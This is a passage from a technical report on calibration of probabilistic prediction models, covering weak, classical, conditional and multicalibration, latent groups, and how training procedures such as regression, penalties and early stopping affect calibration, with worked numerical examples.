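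Adding the low types and the high types as groups fixes this. The chance in the standard population is 0.5, minus 0.3 for members of A, plus 0.4 for high types. Because this chance is the sum of a group part and a type part, calibration within each of A, B, the low types and the high types forces every prediction to equal the true chance. The mean condition in the same four groups is not enough, because the model with errors of 0.1 satisfies it. Calibration would not be enough either if group and type interacted. If the chance were 0.2 for low types in A and high types in B, and 0.6 for everyone else, all four groups would have a mean of 0.4, and predicting 0.4 for everybody would be perfectly multicalibrated.

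The theorem is hard to use as a practical guarantee because its weak learning condition concerns E[Y | X] on every possible set of inputs, and nobody observes E[Y | X]. An approximate version also has severe requirements. For a model with m different prediction values, it guarantees a squared error within 3γ of the minimum if a matching weak learning condition holds and the multicalibration error, measured as an average of squares, is at most γ³/(16m). With 100 prediction values and γ = 0.01, the allowed multicalibration error is about 0.0000000006. A more modest result, which is easier to apply, is that an exactly multicalibrated model has a squared error no higher than that of any function in the collection.

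Fedorova and colleagues show that adding groups can even make the final model worse. They study procedures that repair a model step by step. At each step, the procedure looks at every combination of a group and a prediction value and finds the one where a correction would lower the squared error most. It replaces those predictions with the average outcome and continues until the calibration error in every group is within a tolerance. One of their examples has three equally common inputs:

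| Input | True chance | Original prediction | After repair with group {1, 2} | After repair with {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With only the group {1, 2}, the procedure corrects inputs 1 and 2 separately, because the original model gave them different predictions. With the whole population as an extra group, the most valuable step is to correct inputs 1 and 3 together, since both have a prediction of 0.2. Their average outcome is 0.8, which is also the prediction for input 2, so all three inputs now share one prediction. The procedure then stops because the errors are within the tolerance of 0.2. The squared error is then 0.24 above the minimum, compared with 0.053 when the procedure used one group.

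The loose tolerance is only part of the explanation. If the procedure continues until the calibration error is zero, it reaches predictions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, which is still 0.167 above the minimum. Once inputs 1 and 2 have the same prediction, the procedure cannot use either group to separate them again. The original predictions were wrong but distinguished the two inputs, and the procedure lost that distinction because of the extra group.

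Fedorova and colleagues also prove a necessary condition for new groups to lower the error. Either a correction on a new group must at some step be worth more than every correction on the old groups, or the model repaired on the old groups must still fail on a new one. If neither happens, the procedure takes the same steps as before and ends with the same model. In their experiments, they estimated the reliability of answers by Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on four question-answering benchmarks. Adding groups based on the chain of thought to groups based on topic lowered the squared error by 4.5% to 15.0%. Used alone, chain-of-thought groups did better than topic groups on three benchmarks and worse on the fourth, where their error was 0.125, compared with 0.114 for topic groups.

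### A group that the inputs only hint at

In all these examples, the inputs determine the group. When they do not, the group is latent, and even the best predictions given the inputs can have an average that differs from the group's average outcome.

Let G be a fair coin toss for each case. The chance of the outcome is 0.7 if G = 1 and 0.4 if G = 0. The inputs give only a probability p that G = 1, which is 0.2 for half the cases and 0.8 for the other half, and they contain no other information about the outcome. The best prediction given the inputs is then

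E[Y | X] = 0.7p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.3p,

which is 0.46 when p is 0.2 and 0.64 when p is 0.8. Among the members of G = 1, 80% have p = 0.8 and 20% have p = 0.2, so their average prediction is

0.64 × 0.8 + 0.46 × 0.2 = 0.604.

The true mean for G = 1 is 0.7. For G = 0, the average prediction is 0.496 and the true mean is 0.4. An auditor who learned G and averaged the predictions within each group would find a difference of 0.108, while the average outcomes differ by 0.3. The ratio of these differences, 0.36, equals the variance of p divided by the variance of G. It would be 1 if the inputs revealed G completely and 0 if they contained no information about it.

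A different model can restore the group means. There are two predictions to set, one for each value of p, and two averages to match, so the only solution is to predict 0.3 when p is 0.2 and 0.8 when p is 0.8.

| Model | Prediction at p = 0.2 | Prediction at p = 0.8 | Average for G = 1 | Average for G = 0 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best given the inputs | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.604 | 0.496 | 0.2394 |
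| Restores the group means | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2650 |
| Overall mean for everyone | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.2475 |

Both predictions of the second model are 0.16 away from the best ones, which adds 0.16² = 0.0256 to the squared error. That makes it less accurate than a model that ignores the inputs and always predicts 0.55.

The predictor h also isn't weakly calibrated. In the group G = 1, E[Y h(X)] is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, but E[h(X)²] is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.53. In the group G = 0, the two values are 0.16 and 0.20. They differ because the predictions vary within each group but have no relation to the outcome there.

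This is a case of a general rule. Suppose the inputs contain no information about Y beyond what G contains. Then E[Y | X, G] is constant within each latent group. If both conditions hold over G, the limit on how far predictions can spread applies with E[Y | X, G] in place of E[Y | X], so h(X) must also be constant within each latent group and equal to the group mean.

If the group means differ, a model that is weakly calibrated over G has to identify the group from the inputs. In the coin population, cases with p = 0.8 occur in both groups, so the prediction for them would have to equal both group means, 0.7 and 0.4. No model that uses only these inputs can therefore be weakly calibrated over G, however much data it is trained on.

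The rule needs its assumption. Suppose p is 0.1 or 0.9, again equally often, and the inputs also show whether a case is of a high or low type. The types are equally common and unrelated to G and p, and the type raises or lowers the chance by 0.225. A model can now satisfy both conditions over G:

| p | Type | Best prediction given the inputs | Weakly calibrated prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | low | 0.205 | 0.25 |
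| 0.1 | high | 0.655 | 0.475 |
| 0.9 | low | 0.445 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | high | 0.895 | 0.85 |

But its predictions still have to differ from the best ones, so its squared error is 0.017 higher. This part of the conflict arises whenever E[Y | X] has the wrong average in a latent group. Any model with the right average there has a higher squared error, because E[Y | X] is the unique minimiser. Training that minimises squared error will therefore tend to produce the wrong group averages here.

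Which model is preferable depends on its use. For deciding about individual cases from the inputs alone, 0.46 and 0.64 are the right predictions. Someone who wants the group means should not take them from those predictions, but recording G or estimating the group difference from the membership scores p, where possible, is better than distorting the model. The two uses do not conflict if the inputs determine G and only the analyst's record of it is missing.

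Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, study a related problem in which a single predictor has to work for several populations, such as the patients of different hospitals, and is chosen to minimise the worst error across them. Even the optimal predictor need not be calibrated for each population, so the same prediction can correspond to different outcome rates in different hospitals. Similarly, in the coin population, among cases with a prediction of 0.64, the outcome occurs in 70% of those with G = 1 and 40% of those with G = 0. Each hospital could recalibrate the predictor for its own patients, but only because it knows which patients are its own.

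### Pooled predictions and latent beliefs

The prediction of 0.64 is a pooled prediction, an average over cases from different latent groups. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) study pooling in models that predict which answer people will choose, in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*. Their example is a question about how viewers feel when they look at Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. In one population, half the viewers see a peaceful night and feel content, while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad. In another, every viewer is torn equally between the two feelings. A prediction of 50% for each answer is calibrated in both populations.

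The divided population is an extreme version of the coin example, with p equal to 0.5 for everyone and group means of 1 and 0. The prediction of 0.5 is right on average across all viewers but wrong by 0.5 in each half. The torn population has no such groups, so 0.5 is right for everyone.

Ordinary training can't distinguish these populations. It compares each prediction with one person's answer, so the average score depends only on how often people choose each answer. A score is strictly proper if its expected value is best only when the prediction equals the true probabilities. Squared error and the log score (the logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer) are both strictly proper. Li and colleagues note that under such a score, the best single prediction is the pooled one.

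They also calculate how much pooling worsens predictions. Let B be a person's latent belief, x the question, and Y the answer. Compared with predicting from the belief, pooling lowers the average log score by I(Y; B | x), the mutual information between the answer and the belief given the question. This is one bit in the divided population and zero in the torn one. In the coin population, pooling raises the squared error from 0.225, which a forecaster who knew G would achieve, to 0.2394, an increase of 0.0144.

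Often the analyst has some recorded label L, such as a person's country or political party, which is related to the belief but doesn't determine it. If the label says nothing about the answer beyond what the belief does, the cost splits into two parts:

I(Y; B | x) = I(Y; L | x) + I(Y; B | L, x).

Predicting separately for each label recovers only I(Y; L | x), the information that the label L gives about the answer Y once the input x is known. The rest is lost because people with the same label can hold different beliefs, and their answers are still pooled. A model can therefore be weakly calibrated over every recorded demographic group and still predict the wrong average answer for people who share a belief found in several of those groups.

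Collecting more than one outcome per input can reveal pooling. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a calibrated predictor that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, either because the coin is fair or because the predictor cannot distinguish coins with opposite biases. The paper proposes training on pairs of independent responses to the same input. If half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, two tosses of the same coin both land heads 41% of the time, compared with 25% for fair coins.

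Whether a pair of outcomes can distinguish the two populations depends on what the outcomes have in common. Two people looking at the same painting each have their own belief, so their answers are independent given the painting, and each possible pair of answers is equally frequent in both populations. Two answers from the same viewer would distinguish the populations if torn viewers decided afresh each time, because the answers would always match in the divided population and match half the time in the torn one.

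Li and colleagues instead train a model to list the beliefs people might hold about a question, how common each belief is, and how its holders would answer. During training, they use Bayes' rule to estimate which belief probably produced each observed answer. In a synthetic test, each simulated rater followed one of four known rules and gave labels that matched that rule 70% of the time. The method recovered the groups almost perfectly. On real data, compared with the strongest alternative, it reduced the mismatch between predicted and actual answers within labelled groups by up to 44% for text and up to 12% for images.

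The beliefs the model lists for real people are less certain. For one landscape, it predicted that 41% of Arabic-language annotators would choose awe, but 80% did. It also gave a 37% share to a belief associated with sadness, an emotion no annotator chose. Different lists of beliefs can also fit the same answers equally well, and even a correct list doesn't show which belief a new viewer holds. If we know nothing else about someone from the divided population, the best single prediction is still 0.5.

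## How the condition relates to classical calibration of forecasts

Weak calibration sorts cases by group, while classical calibration sorts them by the prediction they received. Classical calibration comes from weather forecasting, where a forecaster issues a probability of rain every day and soon finds out whether it rained.

### The weather forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast value. This can be checked by grouping days with similar forecasts and finding the share of rainy days in each group. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), calls the plot of these shares against the forecasts the calibration curve, which is the diagonal when the forecaster is well calibrated. For a model, the same condition is E[Y | h(X)] = h(X).

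Dawid cites work from 1977 showing that experienced weather forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated. Calibration alone doesn't make their forecasts good, because someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is also well calibrated, even though those forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

Dawid's main theorem compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days over a "test set" of days. Any rule may select the days, as long as it uses only what the forecaster knows when making each forecast. (A rule that used the outcomes could select only dry days, and even a good forecaster could fail.) Under the theorem, coherent forecasters (those whose probabilities obey the laws of probability) who learn each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that the two averages will converge as the test set grows. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in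 *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, add that without this feedback, coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent.

Forecasters can be certain that they are calibrated and still be wrong. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent but will soon turn out to be wrong. Oakes (1985) showed that no method of forming probabilities can guarantee calibration. If the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it, the calibration curve departs from the diagonal.

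Dawid was troubled that coherent forecasters can't admit that they might be miscalibrated, and can't correct their forecasts if they are. He didn't see this problem with a statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because its users never regarded it as infallible and can modify it when its predictions fail.

Classical calibration and averages within groups can both be checked on test sets, which are selected sets of days. Selecting days by their forecast gives the calibration curve, and selecting them by some other feature gives a check like the mean condition. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster assumes that rain on one day is independent of rain on another, and forecasts rain with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. Suppose it rains on 70% of the days after a rainy day and 30% of the days after a dry one. Half of all days are then rainy, so the forecasts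 settle at 50% and the forecaster is well calibrated. But on days after rain, the average forecast is 50% and it rains 70% of the time, so the mean condition fails when W is yesterday's weather.

### Sequences and populations

Weak calibration applies to a fixed model and a fixed population, whereas Dawid considers a sequence of forecasts with no fixed population. With a fixed population, classical calibration is trivial to achieve because, as Gopalan and Hu note, one can always predict the average outcome.

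Calibration is much harder to achieve for an arbitrary sequence. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. A forecaster who can't randomise loses, because an opponent who knows the forecaster's method can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. A forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run against any sequence, although the guaranteed error shrinks so slowly that halving it takes about eight times as many days. *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* gives a method for the sequence version of calibration within groups, in which forecasts are calibrated separately on each of a list of subsequences, such as the odd-numbered days or the days after rain.

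Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proves that any two calibrated sequences of forecasts based on the same information must agree in the long run. His criterion is much stricter than classical calibration because it covers every test set that a computable rule can select from the available information, including test sets defined by group. Classical calibration does not guarantee agreement. In the standard population, the constant 0.55 and the true chances are both classically calibrated but never agree.

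Hardt and Kim cite this paper when they write that weak calibration "relaxes traditional notions of calibration". Weak calibration does relax Dawid's broad criterion, but it doesn't relax classical calibration in the usual, narrow sense, because a model can satisfy either one without the other.

### One equation for the whole family

Most of the conditions in play are versions of a single equation:

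E[Y | V] = E[h(X) | V]

Here V is the information used to sort the cases. Among cases with the same V, the average outcome must equal the average prediction.

| What V contains | What the equation requires |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a constant) | The model is right on average overall |
| W | The mean condition |
| h(X) | Classical calibration |
| h(X) and W | Conditional calibration |
| X | The model returns the best prediction given the inputs |

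When V includes the prediction, the right side of the equation is just h(X), since cases with the same V have the same prediction.

If the equation holds for V, it also holds for any coarser information that V determines, for the same reason that the mean condition still holds when groups are merged. So conditional calibration implies both classical calibration and the mean condition, and each of these implies that the model is right on average overall. The prediction E[Y | X] is always classically calibrated because the inputs determine it. If the inputs also determine the group, it is conditionally calibrated too. Otherwise its average within a group can differ from the group's average outcome, as in the coin population.

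Nobody can verify the last row of the table directly when no two cases share the same inputs. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves a result of this kind for forecasts that give a probability for every possible range of a numerical outcome. It shows that no test on a finite dataset can confirm that a forecaster without randomness is calibrated for each individual input.

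The product condition isn't a version of the equation, because it weights each outcome by its prediction. But it follows from conditional calibration. Among cases with the same prediction and group, h(X) is a fixed number, so one can average the outcomes first and multiply afterwards:

E[Y h(X) | W] = E[ h(X)·E[Y | h(X), W] | W ] = E[h(X)² | W].

Together with the mean condition, this proves that conditional calibration implies weak calibration.

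The conditions can also be compared using simulated outcomes, where each case is assigned a yes with probability h(X). Gopalan and Hu show that a model is classically calibrated exactly when the pairs of prediction and real outcome have the same distribution as the pairs of prediction and simulated outcome. For conditional calibration, the distributions must still match when the group is added to each pair. Weak calibration requires only that, within each group, real and simulated outcomes have the same average and the same average when multiplied by the prediction.

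### Neither condition implies the other

Five models of the standard population show that a model can meet one of the conditions and fail another. Each model's predictions are listed for the low and high types in A, then for those in B.

| Model | Predictions | Classically calibrated | Mean condition | Weakly calibrated | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chances | 0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | 0.185 |
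| Type average | 0.35, 0.75, 0.35, 0.75 | yes | no | no | 0.2075 |
| Group mean | 0.4, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 | yes | yes | yes | 0.225 |
| Overall mean | 0.55 for everyone | yes | no | no | 0.2475 |
| Swapped | 0.6, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 | no | yes | no | 0.345 |

A model that predicts 0.55 for everyone is classically calibrated, because the outcome occurs in 55% of cases. But its prediction is 0.15 too high for group A and 0.15 too low for group B. The type-average model's average predictions for the two groups have the same errors, although the model is more accurate than the weakly calibrated group-mean model.

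*Regression diagnostics meets forecast evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2023) expresses a model's average loss as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Discrimination measures how much the predictions would help if they were corrected to match the calibration curve. For squared error in this population, uncertainty is 0.2475 for every model. The type-average model has no miscalibration and a discrimination of 0.04. The swapped model has the same discrimination as the true chances, 0.0625, but its miscalibration of 0.16 more than cancels this out.

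Qiao (2026) points out in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that every perfectly calibrated model divides the inputs into parts and predicts the average outcome in each part. Four types can be divided in 15 ways, but two of these give the same model, which predicts 0.55 for everyone, so there are 14 different perfectly calibrated models. Only the four that never combine types from different groups are weakly calibrated over A and B.

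For a model that is weakly but not classically calibrated, take a population with a single group and three equally common predictions:

| Prediction | True rate | Rate minus prediction | Prediction × rate | Prediction squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Average: 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Both conditions for weak calibration hold, but none of the three predictions matches its true rate.

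A counterexample of this kind needs at least three different predictions in a group. If there are only two, the mean condition requires the errors to average to zero, and the product condition requires the same after each error is multiplied by its prediction. Since the two predictions differ, both errors must be zero. With three types, the two equations do not determine the three predictions. If the three types are equally common and their chances differ, at most five models are classically calibrated, but infinitely many are weakly calibrated.

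A model can even satisfy both conditions without being conditionally calibrated. Let C and D be equally large groups in which the three predictions are again equally common:

| Prediction | True rate in C | True rate in D | True rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The model is classically calibrated because, overall, each prediction matches its outcome rate. It is also weakly calibrated because in both groups the average outcome is 0.5 and the average product is 0.31. But a prediction of 0.5 corresponds to an outcome rate of 30% in C and 70% in D. So the same score can mean different things in different groups even when a model is both weakly and classically calibrated.

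### Weak calibration as a straight line

A linear regression of outcomes on predictions finds the line a + b·h(X) with the lowest squared error. Within a group, the best a and b satisfy two equations:

E[Y − a − b·h(X) | W] = 0

E[h(X)(Y − a − b·h(X)) | W] = 0

With a = 0 and b = 1, these equations become the mean condition and the product condition. If the predictions vary within the group, the equations have only one solution, so weak calibration means that the group's regression line has intercept 0 and slope 1. If everyone in the group gets the same prediction, the slope has no definite value, and weak calibration only requires the prediction to equal the group's mean outcome.

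Classical calibration requires every point of the calibration curve to lie on the diagonal. In the single-group example, the three points lie 0.1 above, 0.2 below and 0.1 above the diagonal, but the best-fitting line through them is still the diagonal.

The slope summarizes what is wrong with a model. The overconfident model, which predicts 0 and 1 for two halves of a population whose true chances are 0.3 and 0.7, has a line with intercept 0.3 and slope 0.4. An underconfident model that predicts 0.4 and 0.6 for the same halves has intercept −0.5 and slope 2. The swapped model has a slope of −1 in each group because it ranks the types in reverse order.

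The regression has to be run separately in each group. For the type-average model, the line for the whole population has intercept 0 and slope 1, but the intercept is −0.15 in group A and +0.15 in group B. The slope is 1 in both groups, so an analyst who checked only the slopes would also miss the problem.

A slope far from 1 can also exaggerate a small failure. When the mean condition holds, the slope in a group is

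b = 1 + (E[Y h(X) | W] − E[h(X)² | W]) / Var(h(X) | W).

Gopalan and Hu describe a population with two equally common inputs, one whose outcome is always no and one whose outcome is always yes. A model that predicts 0.49 for the first and 0.51 for the second misses the product condition by only 0.0049. But the variance of its predictions is 0.0001, so its slope is 50. Both the slope and the gap in the product condition are worth reporting, because the large slope means the model greatly understates a real difference, while the small gap means tiny changes to the predictions would make the model weakly calibrated.

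Economists call this regression the Mincer-Zarnowitz test, after Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz, who proposed it in 1969. Economists regress actual values on forecasts and test whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. This tests weak calibration within a group, or over the whole population when there is a single series of forecasts with no grouping. Every classically calibrated model is weakly calibrated over the whole population.

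Medical researchers use a similar regression to check risk models, but they work with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and the regression, which goes back to work by the statistician David Cox in 1958, is

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the prediction.

The coefficient b is the "calibration slope". When a = 0 and b = 1 give the best fit, the mean condition holds, and so does a version of the product condition with the log-odds of the prediction in place of the prediction. The two regressions can have different slopes. For three equally common predictions of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 with true rates of 0.15, 0.2 and 0.55, the ordinary regression has a slope of exactly 1, while the medical calibration slope is about 0.93. Very small and very large predictions also have more influence on the medical regression because it uses log-odds. For example, predictions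 of 0.001 and 0.1 differ by less than 0.1, but their log-odds are −6.9 and −2.2.

### The same names for different conditions

"Weak calibration" means a different condition in each of three literatures. Van Calster and colleagues (2016), writing about medical risk models, use it for an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 in the log-odds regression. This condition applies only to the population as a whole, so a model can meet it and still be wrong on average for men and for women. They call classical calibration "moderate" and use "strong" for a model whose predictions match the average outcome for every combination of inputs.

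Kakade and Foster (2008) use "weak calibration" for a condition on sequences that Gopalan and Hu call smooth calibration. In a fixed population, it requires

|E[w(h(X))(Y − h(X))]| ≤ α for every smooth test w.

A smooth test has values between −1 and 1 and changes by no more than its input does. Classical calibration also allows tests that jump, for instance from 0 to 1 at a prediction of 0.5. Smoothness makes a difference only when α is above zero, because smooth tests can approximate tests that jump arbitrarily closely.

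With a tolerance, the difference can be large. For the model that predicts 0.49 and 0.51, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a prediction and its true rate, is 0.49, while the smooth calibration error is 0.0049. Both errors would be zero if the model predicted 0.5 for both inputs, so the smooth version reflects how close the model is to a calibrated one. Smoothness also helps in the game against an opponent, because Kakade and Foster showed that a forecaster can meet their condition without randomising.

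Smooth calibration within each group is stronger than Hardt and Kim's condition, although the two share a name. It implies both the mean and product conditions, because a constant and the prediction itself are both smooth tests. Gopalan and colleagues place the smooth version above every fixed degree in their hierarchy and below full multicalibration. But smooth calibration over a whole population implies nothing about the groups within it.

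The term "conditional calibration" is also confusing because Gneiting and Resin use it differently. They call a forecast conditionally calibrated when it is right among cases with the same forecast, which for a predicted mean is classical calibration. They call it unconditionally calibrated when it is right on average overall. They deliberately leave out other information about the cases, following Dawid's principle that forecasts should be judged only by comparing them with outcomes. In this report, conditional calibration always involves a group as well as a prediction.

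Classical calibration has had many names. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, list "reliability", "realism" and "unbiasedness in the small" from the 1960s and 1970s, when "unbiasedness in the large" meant a weaker condition. For numerical outcomes such as insurance claims, they call it "expectation-calibration", and others have called it "self-consistency" or "auto-calibration". Zhao and colleagues use "average calibration" for a different condition, which requires, for instance, that half of all outcomes fall below the predicted median. A forecaster can meet this requirement even if every man's outcome is below his predicted median and every woman's is above hers.

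"Calibration" has so many competing uses that the safest way to interpret a claim of calibration is to check which cases its equation averages over.

### What a decision maker can rely on

Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and being caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would carry an umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. Gopalan and Hu show that the same rule is best for someone who has only a classically calibrated forecast, even if better forecasts exist. It rains on a fraction v of the days with a forecast of v, so the action that is best for a true chance of v is also best for those days. The argument works for any losses and any set of actions. Conversely, if treating the forecast as the true chance is the best use of it in every decision, then the forecast is classically calibrated.

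A calibrated forecast also lets people predict the total loss from a policy. Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, shows that calibration on a finite set of predictions is enough for this, without an infinite long run. If it rains on exactly 30 of 100 days with a 30% forecast, and carrying an umbrella means a loss of 0.1 on a dry day and none on a rainy day, then carrying one on all 100 days gives a total loss of 7.

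Small calibration errors do limited damage. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Gopalan and Hu's bounds imply that an expected calibration error of 0.05 lowers a decision maker's average payoff by at most 0.1 per decision. In the decision problem where the error does the most damage, it lowers the average payoff by at least 0.0025.

Weak calibration supports decisions about whole groups, such as how much money a lender should set aside for the expected defaults in each age band. For yes-or-no outcomes, the product condition also gives the model's expected squared error in each group, which is the average of h(X)(1 − h(X)). In the single-group example this is 0.19, the same as the error computed from the true rates.

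Matching each group's average outcome is not enough for decisions about individuals. In that example, a lender who rejects applicants with a predicted default risk of 40% or more would reject everyone with a prediction of 0.5, although only 30% of them would default.

Suppose a company sells contracts that pay 1 if the outcome occurs, and charges the model's prediction for each. Under weak calibration, a buyer breaks even on average in any group by buying the same number of contracts on every case, or a number proportional to the price. But in the single-group example, a buyer who takes only the contracts priced at 0.2 gains 0.1 on each, on average. Classical calibration rules out an average profit for anyone who chooses by price alone, but a buyer who also knows the group may still profit. Under the type-average model, which is only classically calibrated, someone who buys contracts on members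 of B gains an average of 0.15 on each. Conditional calibration rules out an average profit even for buyers who choose by both price and group.

The guarantee that classical calibration is sufficient for good decisions assumes that the decision maker has no other useful information. Jessica Hullman, in a 2024 post on a statistics blog, objects that people often forget this assumption. She writes that the result can "border on tautological" when the assumption holds. The result can fail when the decision maker has other information, and she points to a demonstration by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez that a calibrated prediction may not let a better-informed person find the best policy. A doctor, for example, may notice a patient's mood or ask a question that the model's designers never thought of. Hospitals often keep a human in charge because they expect the human to have information that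 the model lacks.

The objection seems right, and the standard population illustrates it. Suppose a treatment is worthwhile when the chance of the outcome is at least 50%. A doctor who sees only the calibrated prediction of 0.55 should treat everyone, but one who also knows each patient's group should treat only the members of B, since the chance in A is 40%.

If the model were conditionally calibrated over A and B, the second doctor could trust its prediction, because knowing the patient's group would add nothing to it. But conditional calibration helps only with the information in W. A doctor who can recognise a patient's type should still override the group-mean model for high types in A, even though that model is conditionally calibrated over A and B.

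Adding the doctor's information to W works only if the model's inputs reveal that information, which they don't in the coin population. A doctor there who can see G has to combine it with the prediction, and needs to know how the outcome varies with both.

Hullman's other concern is accountability. Doctors may have to show that they could not have made a better decision for a particular patient with the information they had. Calibration isn't enough to show this, because many models can be calibrated and still give the same patient different predictions. She also notes that a forecaster can achieve calibration against an opponent by adding noise to the forecasts. The noise keeps the long-run averages right but doesn't help explain why one patient received a 30% forecast and another 60%.

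## Training or correcting a model to meet the condition

Developers usually train a model by minimising its average loss, often without considering groups. Hardt and Kim remark that loss minimisation implies weak calibration, which would mean that this training meets the condition with almost no extra work. The remark is correct when training can adjust the predictions in each group separately, but several common practices interfere with this.

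### What minimising squared error achieves

For a weakly calibrated model, as the regression equations showed, the best-fitting line in each group leaves the predictions unchanged. Derivatives explain why. Suppose someone changes the predictions in group w from h(X) to a + (1 + b)·h(X). At a = b = 0, the derivatives of the group's squared error are

−2·E[Y − h(X) | W = w] with respect to a, and

−2·E[h(X)(Y − h(X)) | W = w] with respect to b.

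The squared error is a bowl-shaped function of a and b, so it is at its minimum, where no shift and stretch can lower it, if and only if both derivatives are zero. The derivative with respect to a is zero when the mean condition holds, and the derivative with respect to b is zero when the product condition holds.

Real training only gets close to the minimum, which can leave a gap between the average outcome and the average prediction in some groups. Let d(w) be the average outcome in group w minus the average prediction there. Adding d(w) to every prediction in the group lowers the group's squared error by d(w)², and doing this in every group lowers the overall squared error by E[d(W)²]. In the draft textbook *Uncertain*, Roth proves that correcting a single group with a share s of the population lowers the overall squared error by s·d(w)².

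If a model's squared error is within ε of the lowest that such shifts could reach, then E[d(W)²] is at most ε, and the gap in a group with share s of the population is at most √(ε/s). For example, when ε = 0.0001, the average size of the gaps is at most 0.01, but a group with 1% of the population could have a gap of 0.1.

For the constant prediction of 0.55 in the standard population, d(w) is −0.15 in A and 0.15 in B. The formula gives a gain of 0.0225, which matches the drop in squared error when we predict each group's mean instead of the overall mean.

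The product condition has a similar formula. When the mean condition holds, the best straight-line correction in a group reduces mean squared error by q²/Var(h(X) | W = w), where q is E[Y h(X) | W = w] minus E[h(X)² | W = w]. For the swapped model, q is −0.08 and the variance is 0.04 in both groups. The reduction is therefore 0.16, which is the whole difference in mean squared error between the swapped model and the true chances.

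### Regression with group indicators

Some training methods satisfy the mean condition automatically on their training data. Least squares picks coefficients so that the residuals (outcomes minus predictions), multiplied by any input column, sum to zero. If one column is a group indicator, equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, the members' residuals sum to zero, so the group's average prediction equals its average outcome. Logistic regression has the same property because minimising the log loss gives equations of the same form.

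Insurers care about this because a pricing model that gets the total wrong loses money. They call the version for a whole portfolio the balance property. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, notes that it comes from the fitting procedure and holds however the data arose, even if the model is badly wrong. It requires the right link function, the formula that converts a weighted sum of inputs into a prediction. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is the log-odds link of logistic regression, and a model with another link will generally miss the total. The usual repair is to shift the intercept after fitting. Wüthrich proves that, with large samples, fitting the model under the constraint that predicted and observed totals match is more accurate.

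Group indicators don't guarantee the product condition in each group. Suppose both types in B had a chance of 0.5, with the rest of the standard population unchanged. Least squares with indicators for group and type would then give these predictions:

| Group and type | Chance of the outcome | Least-squares prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, low | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A, high | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B, low | 0.5 | 0.4 |
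| B, high | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Both group averages are right. But the regression has the same coefficient for type in both groups, so its predictions understate the difference between types in A and show a difference in B where there is none. The slope of outcomes on predictions is 2 in A and 0 in B. The product condition holds for the population as a whole because the two errors cancel. Fitting a separate least-squares regression in each group would satisfy the condition in both, but would require many more coefficients. Separate logistic regressions would not guarantee this, because their equations involve the log-odds of the prediction instead of the prediction itself.

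### What breaks the condition

Many developers penalize large coefficients to keep a model from fitting noise, and this penalty is one cause of gaps between a group's average prediction and its average outcome. Roth describes a least-squares regression on group indicators with a penalty of η times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gap can be as large as η/(2s) in a group that makes up a share s of the population. With η = 0.01, a group with 5% of the population can have a gap of 0.1.

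Early stopping has a similar effect. Boosted trees and neural networks start from a crude prediction and improve it in small steps, and developers often stop training when the error on separate data stops falling. Suppose a model starts by predicting 0.55 for everyone, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap between each group's average prediction and its average outcome. After ten steps, a gap of 0.15 has shrunk to about 0.05. If noise in another part of the model causes training to stop there, the group's predictions will still be off by about 0.05 on average.

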